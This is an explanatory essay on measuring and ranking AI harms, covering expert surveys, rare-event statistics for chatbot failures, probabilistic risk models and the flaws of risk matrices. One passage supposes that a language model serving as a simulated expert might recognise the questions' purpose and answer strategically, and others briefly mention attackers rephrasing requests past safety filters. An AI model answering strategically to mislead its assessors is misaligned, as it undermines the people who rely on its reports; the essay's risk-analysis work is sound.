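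The probabilities are averages of experts' estimates and are easy to misread. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported in its headline that one scientist in five thinks AI could develop dangerous capabilities, though its summary correctly described a 20% chance of something catastrophic. A panel's mean can be 20% because everyone says 20%, or because four-fifths say 5% and the rest say 80%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the mean may describe few of them well. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people.

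Saeri and colleagues doubt that their anchors are equivalent across kinds of harm. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The lower levels look just as uneven, since election interference ranks as "minor", the same level as a $10,000 loss. An expert who judged false information by its effect on elections could therefore rate it much lower than one who judged it by deaths from bad medical claims, even if both expected the same events.

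The financial column causes a different problem, which is where to set the catastrophic threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left no level for a loss of $50 billion, and ordinary crime may still cause enough damage to reach the higher threshold. At least one expert wrote, about both fraud and cyberattacks, that AI-related damage already exceeds $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, that would count as a catastrophe even in a flourishing society.

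Some of the probability in these results probably reflects an accumulation of frequent harms, and some reflects the sudden disasters most readers will imagine. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, citing American guidelines for dams. That comparison is convincing for a million deaths but much less so for $100 billion lost to scams, which is a serious harm but not very similar to a dam failure.

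It is also unclear what the experts compared AI with. When Slattery (2026) summarised the study in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, forum reader Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they would change little, the experts may have been describing dangers that AI has merely become associated with. One of the study's experts raised the same difficulty using the example of a formula that estimates kidney function. The formula overestimates function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. Analysts would have to decide whether to count all those deaths or only the deaths beyond those expected if doctors used an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance might not cover.

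### One scale or several

People compare unlike harms whether or not they have a scale. Without one, the chatbot company's analysts may rank harms by habit or by the number of complaints. A published scale also makes the company easier to hold to account, because outsiders can see which harms it treated as equally severe, and can object. For example, people could criticise the rubric's treatment of elections because Saeri and colleagues published it.

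The main objection is false equivalence. A table that puts voter suppression beside 99 casualties looks like a measurement, but it is a value judgement. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on better anchors, which could fix slips such as the missing $50 billion and might reduce the worst mismatches. The study seems less likely to settle how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about that, and AI experts have no special authority on the question.

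A single scale can also understate harm to the people it was meant to include. A family that loses $6,000 in housing benefit falls under "negligible" in the financial column, even if it loses its home as a result. Adding up the losses of all affected families doesn't solve this. A thousand such families would lose $6 million, which rates as "substantial", but the total would be the same for a thousand comfortable households that each lost $6,000 and barely noticed. Some harms also have no column. Saeri and colleagues told their experts to rate harm to AI systems under human rights, which the experts found difficult, and the study's main charts omit those ratings.

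The alternative is to rate each dimension separately, as in the MIT incident data. This avoids treating unlike harms as equivalent, but it ranks two hazards only when one is at least as bad as the other on every dimension, which will rarely happen. It also lets a company emphasise whichever of the ten ratings suits it.

A compromise would be to rank hazards roughly on one scale, publish the separate ratings underneath, and report the chance of the top severity level on its own. Analysts would then examine any hazard with an appreciable chance of catastrophe, whatever its mean, so they would examine risk B before risk A.

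## Estimating likelihood, from daily harms to events that have never happened

A likelihood is ambiguous without a denominator, because "one in a million" could mean one in a million messages, users or years. For a service with a billion users, these are very different risks. For everyday harms, analysts can divide the number of cases by the number of uses. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have to estimate the probability by combining evidence about the catastrophe's parts.

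### Small rates and large counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the end of July 2026, Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026) reported that the service had close to a billion weekly users. A day later, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company's own announcement. If the percentage hasn't changed, about 1.5 million users show these signs each week.

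These people are exposed to the hazard of a bad answer at a dangerous moment. Most of them presumably get a reasonable answer, but suppose the service makes matters worse for one in a thousand. That would be 1,500 cases a week, or about 78,000 a year, although the rate is only 1.5 per million users per week. An analyst who saw the rate without the number of users might put this hazard near the bottom of the list.

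OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This isn't comparable with the figure for users, which is three times higher, because only the message figure includes implicit signs. A company could make its product look safer by quoting whichever figure was lower.

The numerator is also hard to measure. OpenAI compares the search for rare conversations to screening for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are healthy. Counting every flag as a case would overestimate the disease's prevalence about a hundredfold. People also disagree about what counts as a bad answer. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses on mental health agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

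OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to estimate these rates before a company releases a model. Researchers take recent conversations, delete the old model's last answer, have the new model write a replacement, and count the bad replacements. They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations, and for one model they registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before its release. Across all the models they studied, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 messages might come out as 15 or as 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

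That is good enough to rank common harms, but the method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour slightly rarer than that would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A run of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it, yet it would happen about a hundred times in a billion conversations.

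### What a clean record proves

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company has run ten million sessions and found no serious injuries. This limits how large the risk could be, though it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

If each session has a probability *p* of causing an injury, the chance of *n* harmless sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the *p* at which this chance is 5%. If *p* were any higher, the company would have seen at least one injury more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

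With ten million clean sessions, the bound is 3 in 10 million, so at a billion sessions a year the record is compatible with up to about 300 injuries a year. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the record isn't enough to establish that. To bring the bound down to one injury a year, the company would need three billion clean sessions, which is three years of its own traffic and more than any test before launch could cover.

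The calculation assumes that every session carries the same risk, that sessions are independent, and that someone notices every injury. All three assumptions are questionable for a chatbot. If the company notices only one injury in ten, the bound rises to 3,000 a year. If the ten million sessions are really 10,000 different requests, each repeated a thousand times by automated customers, the evidence is closer to what 10,000 independent trials would provide, and the bound rises to about 300,000.

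The record can also go out of date. A new model may fail where the old one didn't, and the company would have to start counting again or argue that the two are similar enough for the old record to apply. OpenAI also warns that past conversations may not match later ones after a new tool, a major product change or a world event. But in its own trials, a large part of the error came from imperfect simulation, particularly in the worst cases, so changes in use over the few months between releases may matter less than one would expect.

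The formula's assumption that the next session resembles the last ten million is even less accurate for attackers. Ten million ordinary sessions include few or no serious attempts to build a weapon, so they provide little evidence about what would happen during such an attempt. An attacker also keeps trying different wordings until one works, and may then share that wording with others.

The rule gives almost no information about catastrophes. Chatbots of this kind have been in wide use for about four years. If each year counts as one trial, there are too few trials for the approximation to be accurate, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year.

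### Rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate rare behaviour without running billions of sessions. The method starts from the probability that a given request produces the bad behaviour. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows, so they could extend the trend to as many as a thousand times more requests than they had tested. They applied the method to behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The forecast depends on the trend continuing, which is hard to check at the scale being forecast.

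A model may also answer the same request differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some requests produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method estimated the probabilities of such rare answers with only 5% of the usual number of samples.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They score a model's answers to a set of randomly generated prompts, keep the prompts with the worst answers, and look for variations that do at least as badly. Then they set a threshold for even worse answers and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times, and 30% of the answers in the final set are bad enough to count as failures, the probability of a failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. Each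 factor is large enough to measure with a small sample, and some of their estimates took only 200 evaluations.

Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models for two behaviours that waste computing power: writing far too much and repeating the same phrases. Both are easy to score automatically, unlike bad medical advice. Few users would ever type the test prompts, which a program made by converting random draws into the nearest words or word fragments in another language model. The researchers therefore say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviours happen in real use. The probabilities changed substantially when they used a different source of prompts.

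### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model gives out dangerous instructions wouldn't be the probability of an attack, because someone also has to want the instructions, carry them out and get past the defences. Probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the 1975 reactor study, breaks the whole event into such steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple version for AI:

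P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

The word "given" matters a great deal. Suppose an attacker must pass stages A, B and C, and an analyst thinks the chance of success is 10% at each. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

The analyst isn't sure of the 10%, but might be 90% confident that the true figure for each stage is between 3.3% and 30%. The analyst can combine these ranges with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a possible value for each stage, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 150. The errors partly cancel, because the analyst is unlikely to be far too low on every stage. But an analyst who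 is too optimistic about AI in general might be too low on all of them, which would widen the range to between 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 37.

The stages may also be correlated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI system is good at this whole type of work. If it is, the attacker has a 40% chance of success at each stage. Otherwise, the chance is 2.5%. The average for each stage is still 10% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%), so an analyst who studied the stages separately would not notice the correlation. But an attacker who gets through A probably has a capable system, and so will probably do better at B and C.

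| | Stage A | Stage B, given A | Stage C, given A and B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stages | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Stages that share a cause | 10% | 32.5% | 39.4% | 1.3% |

The risk is about 13 times higher, even though the separate averages are unchanged. Multiplying is correct in both rows, but the formula uses the probability of B after A has succeeded, so substituting the overall average for B would be a mistake.

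Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that the quantities they combine are independent, although a system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting this assumption takes a lot of work because the number of possible correlations grows quickly. Five quantities have ten pairs, and ten quantities have 45. An analyst who adds steps to make the model more realistic also has to estimate more of these correlations, usually without data.

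### Powers of ten

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a likelihood band instead of an exact probability. The highest of the nine bands covers probabilities above 1 in 10, the next covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the rest continue down by factors of ten. Assessors estimate the probability of each step along a path to harm, combine the estimates, and choose a band for the whole scenario over a stated period, such as one or five years.

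Evidence can inform the estimate for any step. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, an assessor might use that figure as partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past it. Evidence that the system lacks a necessary ability would justify a lower likelihood band.

The severity levels rise much faster than the likelihood levels:

| Severity level | Deaths, from | Increase on the level below | Example given for the level |
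|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | 20 | 20 times | A plane crash |
| 3 | 700 | 35 times | The September 11 attacks |
| 4 | 40,000 | 57 times | The Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 88 times | The Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million | 143 times | A third world war |

The thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55 and so on, each the sum of the previous two) and rounding. Wisakanto and colleagues chose a sequence with growing steps because they expect harm from AI to spread through society in a similar way. That is a reason to use growing steps, but it gives little reason to choose Fibonacci numbers in particular. With these thresholds, a mistake of one level in severity usually matters more than a mistake of one level in likelihood.

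Bands show uncertainty but don't remove it. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range covers three bands, and the assessor still has to pick one. When team members disagree, they compare their assumptions and keep the highest estimate that seems well justified.

The final report card likewise shows the highest risk level found, which is a sensible way to keep milder scenarios from averaging away a severe one. But taking the maximum ignores the way separate risks add up. If a system has 20 independent ways to cause the same disaster, each with a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one happening is nearly 1 in 10, which belongs a whole band higher than any of the 20 alone.

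The tables need some corrections. The lowest likelihood level begins at 1 in a trillion, but the level above it stops at 1 in 100 million, so nothing covers the odds in between. Several of the everyday examples meant to help assessors are in the wrong place. Four of a kind in poker is more common than a straight flush, but the table has them the other way round. Rolling a double six three times in a row has odds of about 1 in 47,000, but the table uses it to illustrate odds of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

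In the severity table, the threshold for job losses falls from 12 million at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5, which must be a misprint. The dollar value of a death also drops at level 4, probably because of a missing zero. These errors are easy to fix, but they matter because an assessor with no data will rely heavily on the examples.

The examples also use different denominators. One is the chance that a given person is struck by lightning in a given year, which is about one in a million. With eight billion people in the world, that still means thousands of strikes a year. An assessor who rates a harm "about as likely as being struck by lightning" could mean the chance that it happens to a given user or the chance that it happens to anyone. For a service with a billion users, the first reading gives a billion times as many expected cases as the second.

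### Scenarios and networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two more detailed methods for quantifying AI risk. Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman helped develop one, and Malcolm Murray helped develop the other, so the comparison comes from people with a stake in both.

Murray's approach is *scenario-based*. Analysts choose representative scenarios, such as one type of criminal attacking one type of company. For each scenario, they estimate how often someone tries, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. They estimate the risk without AI from historical data, then ask experts how AI would change each number, given its scores on relevant tests. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates.

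As a hypothetical example, if attackers made 100 attempts a year, 2% succeeded, and each success caused $5 million of damage, the attacks would cost $10 million a year. If AI doubled the attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the cost would rise to $30 million. Analysts could then see how much of the increase came from each change. A companion study of cyberattacks found that AI raised the risk across attack types, sometimes by letting attackers do new things and sometimes by letting them do old things more often.

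Jackson and Raman's approach uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Each node has a table of probabilities for its possible values, given each combination of values of the nodes that feed into it. The aim is to estimate whether a threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network also has nodes for defences.

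A network can represent the shared cause in the three-stage example as a node, "The system is good at this type of work", with arrows to A, B and C. If analysts learn that an attacker has completed stage A, the network raises the probability that the system is capable from 20% to 80%, and the chance of completing all three stages from 1.3% to about 13%. A scenario model that treats the stages as independent would leave B and C at 10% each, so it would put the chance of completing all three at only 1%.

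The tables can become very large, however. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts will have no data for most of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Scenario models usually have the same problem because they describe one likely attack against fixed defences.

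Analysts who want to know which step to block would probably start with scenarios, because these show what each step contributes. A network seems better suited to deciding whether several pieces of related evidence together exceed a threshold. Neither approach makes up for the shortage of data.

### Experts without a track record

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of their workshop with 22 experts. The participants expected the field to need several risk models, partly because different decisions call for different models. They also saw value in comparing models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order, which could be enough for a company choosing between the safeguards.

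Agreement is stronger evidence when the models could have been wrong in different ways. If the models all rely on the same few experts and the same tests, they may agree only because they share a mistake.

The participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A coarse model can cover more of the possible disasters, while a detailed one can show how a particular disaster would happen. Many doubted that more detail was worthwhile with such poor data, since it could make guesses appear to be based on measurements.

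Coverage of possible scenarios is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-established lists of attack methods. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current risk models leave out so many scenarios that they provide a lower bound on total risk. This would follow if the estimates for the included scenarios were accurate, but the total could still be too high if experts greatly exaggerate the risk of a few famous disasters.

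Most of the numbers come from *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks used one form of it. Few people know both a field such as biology and how AI would change work in it. Skilled general forecasters could help, though nobody knows how well they would do on such technical questions.

Some researchers have used language models as simulated experts, and the models' estimates sometimes correlate closely with people's. But the correlation can be high even when every estimate is ten times too low. The workshop paper also points out that this approach is circular, because the company would be using AI to judge the danger of AI. A model that recognised the purpose of the questions might answer strategically.

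Historical data may become less useful as AI spreads. Incident records often omit whether an attacker used AI, and it will be harder to find attacks without it for comparison. Researchers may then have to run controlled trials in which some volunteers get access to a model and others don't. Developers already use such trials to measure how much a model helps novices with hacking tasks. Researchers can use a trial to check one step of a risk model, but not to estimate the chance that an attacker will attempt the whole attack or the number of people who would die.

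Analysts can't check the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe against past outcomes, the way an insurer can check a flood model against past floods. They could confirm that the model is accurate only after the kind of event it is meant to help prevent. Until then, they can vary each assumption and see how much the estimate changes. If replacing one reasonable assumption with another moves the estimate from one in a million to one in a hundred, they at least know to investigate that assumption next.

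Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording each assumption with the evidence for it, so that a new release or attack prompts a revision. The workshop participants feared that the field lacked the resources to keep up.

### Leveson's objection

One lesson Dobbe takes from Leveson's work is that people may understand and communicate risk better by means other than probabilities. A single low probability can cover many dangerous situations, and readers can't tell from it what those situations are or how to prevent them. Dobbe sees the same problem in machine learning, where training may make a bad output less probable but never rules it out. He recommends assuming that the model will fail and asking whether the safeguards around it will work.

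Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Some families lost their homes. A better estimate of the error rate might have helped officials predict how many families would be wrongly accused, but it wouldn't have given those families a quick way to contest the accusation. Dobbe thinks that analyzing how a wrong classification affects a family would have led naturally to such a safeguard.

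Wisakanto and colleagues concede much of this. They say people are bad at distinguishing between very small probabilities, different assessors may reach different results, and no current method can guarantee safety. But they argue that a rough estimate with stated reasons is a better basis for decisions than calling a disaster "plausible". For a disaster that could kill hundreds of millions of people, even a probability well below 1% justifies a lot of work, so the exact figure may not affect the decision. Jackson and colleagues similarly say the purpose is to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty. They also say building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

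The objection and the reply are mostly about different uses of probability. Leveson's argument is strong against a company that calculates a risk of one in ten million and concludes that its chatbot needs no further safeguards. It is weaker when a company uses likelihoods to decide which hazards to study first. Five safety analysts with 50 hazards can't study them all at once, and if they refuse to estimate likelihoods, they will still choose an order, probably with less thought and no record of their reasons.

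These two uses also need different evidence. A rough lower bound on a hazard's likelihood may be enough to justify working on it, because scenarios left out of the estimate would only add to the risk. The company needs a credible upper bound to declare a system safe, and nobody yet has a reliable way to produce one for an unprecedented catastrophe.

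## The risk matrix and how it misranks extreme harms

Once analysts have rated each hazard's severity and likelihood, they have to combine the two ratings into a priority. Most use a risk matrix, a table with severity along one side, likelihood along the other and a priority level in each cell. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), matrices have become so common that everyone uses them without question.

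Risk matrices work tolerably well for hazards that kill a few people at most, but they are much less reliable for catastrophes, mainly because the top severity category usually has no upper limit.

### The military matrix

The Department of Defense sorts accidents into four severity categories. Category 1, "catastrophic", includes any accident that kills at least one person. Category 2, "critical", includes permanent partial disability and injuries that put at least three people in hospital. Category 3, "marginal", covers injuries that cause at least one lost day of work, and category 4, "negligible", covers injuries that cause none. The department rates likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A separate level, F, is only for hazards that designers have removed, so training and warnings can't move a hazard to that level.

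| Severity | A. Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | B. Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | C. Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | D. Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | E. Improbable (under 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2. Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3. Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
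| 4. Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The priority level determines who may accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a top acquisition executive must approve a high risk, and a program executive officer, one tier down, must approve a serious risk. The program manager can accept a medium or low risk. Representatives of the equipment's users must also agree to any high or serious risk. One strength of this system is that a manager with a deadline can't approve the worst hazards alone.

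The numbers in the column headings come from an optional appendix. Each program has to document its own numbers and choose a denominator, such as one flight hour or the life of one vehicle. For the chatbot, the choice of denominator can decide the priority. If one medical conversation in 50 million ends in a death, a death is "improbable" per conversation, and the risk is therefore medium. But with a hundred million such conversations a week, the standard's wording for a whole fleet would make deaths "frequent" and the risk high.

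### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) adapted this matrix to Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code. They kept the five likelihood levels but widened the severity categories to include harms such as discrimination, radicalization and bad decisions based on false information. They had too little data to calculate probabilities, so they judged likelihood partly from tests of what Codex could do.

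Their most urgent level was "unacceptable", which meant stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. Below it came "undesirable", which needed a decision by upper management, then "acceptable with management review" and "acceptable without review". Compared with the military matrix, they raised the priority of three cells, none of them in the catastrophic row. They published three sample hazards:

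| Hazard | Initial rating | Decision | Main controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious groups use the model to help build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E | Acceptable with management review | Limits on the number of requests and on generating helper functions | 3E |
| The model writes biased code, such as a program that assumes only two genders | 2B | Unacceptable | Usage rules, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C |
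| The model continues a programmer's buggy code with more bugs, which leave users' data insecure | 2B | Unacceptable | Security analysis tools, targeted training | 2C |

Biased code and buggy code both ranked two levels above help with weapons. Help with weapons was rated 1E because Codex could only do narrow, tightly specified tasks and was far from able to design an aircraft's software. It struggled to keep track of four or more related variables, and it had not written correct code for any task that required several processes to coordinate.

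An assessor can no longer justify "improbable" by saying that models can't write large programs. Leading models now work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The new rating is still unsettled, since building a weapon takes more than software. If the probability is now above one in a million, the rating becomes at least 1D, and the decision moves to upper management. Khlaaf and colleagues expected that this risk might grow as the model advanced, and listed continuous evaluation of its abilities as the way to check the rating.

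Two other features of the analysis are harder to defend. The controls on the weapons hazard supposedly reduced its severity from category 1 to category 3, which covers injuries to a few people. Limiting requests might delay someone who is building a weapon, but a finished weapon would still kill. (The change had no practical effect, because 1E and 3E lead to the same decision.)

The top category is also very broad, because it includes any "direct harm", which the paper defines to include emotional injury and the denial of an important service. On a literal reading, an abusive reply that causes someone to suffer belongs in the same row as a weapon that kills thousands.

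### Three hazards in the top row

The same problem is easier to see in the military matrix. Suppose hazard A would kill one person and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening during a system's life. Hazard B would kill a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Hazard C would kill all eight billion people alive and has a 1 in 2 million chance. Multiplying each hazard's deaths by its probability gives its expected deaths.

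| Hazard | Deaths | Probability | Likelihood level | Priority | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 200 | Occasional | High | 0.005 |
| B | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | Remote | Serious | 100 |
| C | 8 billion | 1 in 2 million | Improbable | Medium | 4,000 |

The matrix ranks the three hazards in reverse order of expected deaths. Hazard A ranks above hazard B, although B's expected deaths are 20,000 times greater. The program manager could accept the risk of human extinction, while the top acquisition executive would have to decide whether to accept the risk of a single death.

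People can reasonably dispute whether expected deaths are the right measure. Some would put hazard B first because they consider a 1 in 2 million chance too speculative to act on. Putting hazard A first is much harder to defend.

Changing the likelihood bands would not help. All three hazards are in the same severity row, and within a row, a less likely hazard never gets a higher priority, so new bands could at most produce a tie. However, the Department of Defense designed its matrix for equipment such as trucks and helicopters, where one accident rarely kills more than a few dozen people. It also lets programs use a different matrix with formal approval.

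The wide bands cause separate errors. "Remote" covers a thousandfold range, so a 1 in 900,000 chance of one death gets the same rating as a 1 in 1,100 chance of a million deaths, although the expected deaths differ by a factor of about 800 million. According to a presentation published by NDIA, the American defence industry association, the committee that chose the numbers had too few levels to go down in steps of ten, so it skipped from one in 1,000 to one in a million. It took the second figure, which had seemed "unapproachable", from munitions work. By 2024, a working group led by the Air Force and Navy had listed gaps to fix in the standard, according to later NDIA slides.

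Wide bands can also mislead a company about where to spend its money. Suppose it can afford to make only one hazard, A or B, ten times less likely. Hazard A would drop from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, which moves it from "occasional" to "remote" and lowers its risk rating from high to serious, but prevents only 0.0045 expected deaths. Hazard B would drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, which prevents 90 expected deaths but leaves it in the same cell. A manager who has to report fewer high risks each quarter would spend the money on hazard A.

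### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such errors are partly built into the format. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One cause is *range compression*, in which very different risks get the same rating, as in the "remote" example. Matrices can also give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. And because the categories are open to interpretation, two people may give the same risks opposite ratings.

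Some of the matrix's misranking follows from simple geometry, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for non-specialists. If severity is on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, each from 0 to 1, and risk is their product, then the points (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2) both have a risk of 0.1. The curve through all points with that risk slopes downwards. The borders of a matrix's cells are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow the curve. Wherever two cells with different ratings meet, some hazards just inside the higher-rated cell will have a lower risk than some just inside the lower-rated one.

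Cox asked how good a matrix could be despite this. He set three modest conditions:

- Every hazard in the top category (red) is a greater risk than every hazard in the bottom category (green).
- A gradual rise in probability and severity never jumps straight from green to red.
- Equal risks get the same colour as far as possible, at least at the two extremes.

He proved that in any such matrix, every cell in the lowest-likelihood row and the lowest-severity column must be green. In a three-by-three matrix with three colours, the only possible colouring has a single red cell, where likelihood and severity are both highest. Many published matrices fail these tests. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the oil and gas papers it examined used inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

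A matrix that meets Cox's conditions gives its lowest priority to every hazard in the lowest likelihood band, however severe. That is reasonable on Cox's scale, where severity stops at 1. But if severity is a number of deaths with no upper limit, the cell for the lowest likelihood and highest severity contains both negligible and enormous risks, so no single colour is right for all of them. The Department of Defense rates that cell "medium", which is too high for a 1 in a billion chance of one death and far too low for hazard C.

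### Why frequent and catastrophic harms make it worse

Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when the frequency of hazards falls as their severity rises. In a simple version of his example, frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, and the matrix has four cells, divided at 0.5 on each axis. The matrix rates a hazard low if it is low on both axes, and medium if it is high on only one.

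| Severity | Frequency | True risk | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125, and every hazard rated low has a risk above 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks any medium hazard and any low hazard in the wrong order, and a manager would do better choosing between them at random.

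The formula is artificial, but the general pattern is common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that people have already worked to make the most serious hazards rarer. The pattern probably also arises because a product that often caused disasters would soon leave the market, and because large disasters usually need several things to go wrong together. Analysts contribute to it too, by leaving harms that are both rare and trivial off their lists. The chatbot company's list would therefore have drug errors near one corner and pathogens near the opposite one, with few entries in the corners where a matrix works best.

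Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether this causes trouble in practice, using 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand, which confirmed the range compression. But no infection rated low had a higher risk than one rated medium. The misranking appeared only after they added four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that people should not abandon matrices altogether, but should use them to inform decisions rather than make them.

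This is mildly reassuring, but it is a single small test, and the true risks it used were partly a matter of judgement. The researchers assigned HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein-Barr virus, which is very common and usually mild, a severity of 100. Multiplying severity by frequency made Epstein-Barr's risk 900 times that of HIV. Someone who thought HIV was a million times worse than Epstein-Barr, rather than a thousand times, would rank HIV as the greater risk.

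AI catastrophes may also not be rare. The Delphi panel's average estimate for dangerous capabilities would be "frequent" on the military scale and therefore high priority, while the much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments range from "remote" to "occasional". A matrix is most misleading if the sceptics are right about the probability, because it then ranks a small chance of a million deaths below a moderate chance of one death. If the pessimists are right, the catastrophe gets the top rating, but may share it with dozens of minor hazards.

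### Official ratings for a helicopter

All of these results assume that the severity and likelihood ratings are correct. Leveson argued in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that the likelihood ratings in particular are often wrong. She compared the official ratings for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter with the results of her own method, STPA.

The official assessors had rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, relying on backup hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objected that neither would help if the requirements were wrong.

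The assessors had also given low likelihoods to several other failures, including lost communications. Lost communication between a Black Hawk crew, air controllers and F-15 pilots was part of a 1994 friendly-fire accident. According to Leveson, the STPA team found realistic and fairly likely ways for all the supposedly improbable failures to happen. The team also found hazards in which nothing failed. For example, the official assessment considered damage to a power unit that keeps ice off the rotor blades, but not a crew forgetting to switch on the unit's generator.

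Leveson's second case was a naval vessel with a computerised positioning system. The operators used the official assessment and ignored the STPA, and within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the accident sounds like a scenario the STPA had identified.

Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and she has an interest in STPA's success. A method that produces long lists of scenarios is likely to include whatever accident happens next, and she doesn't say how many of the scenarios never occurred. But she knew of no scientific evaluation of whether matrices predict accidents, so their supporters had no better evidence.

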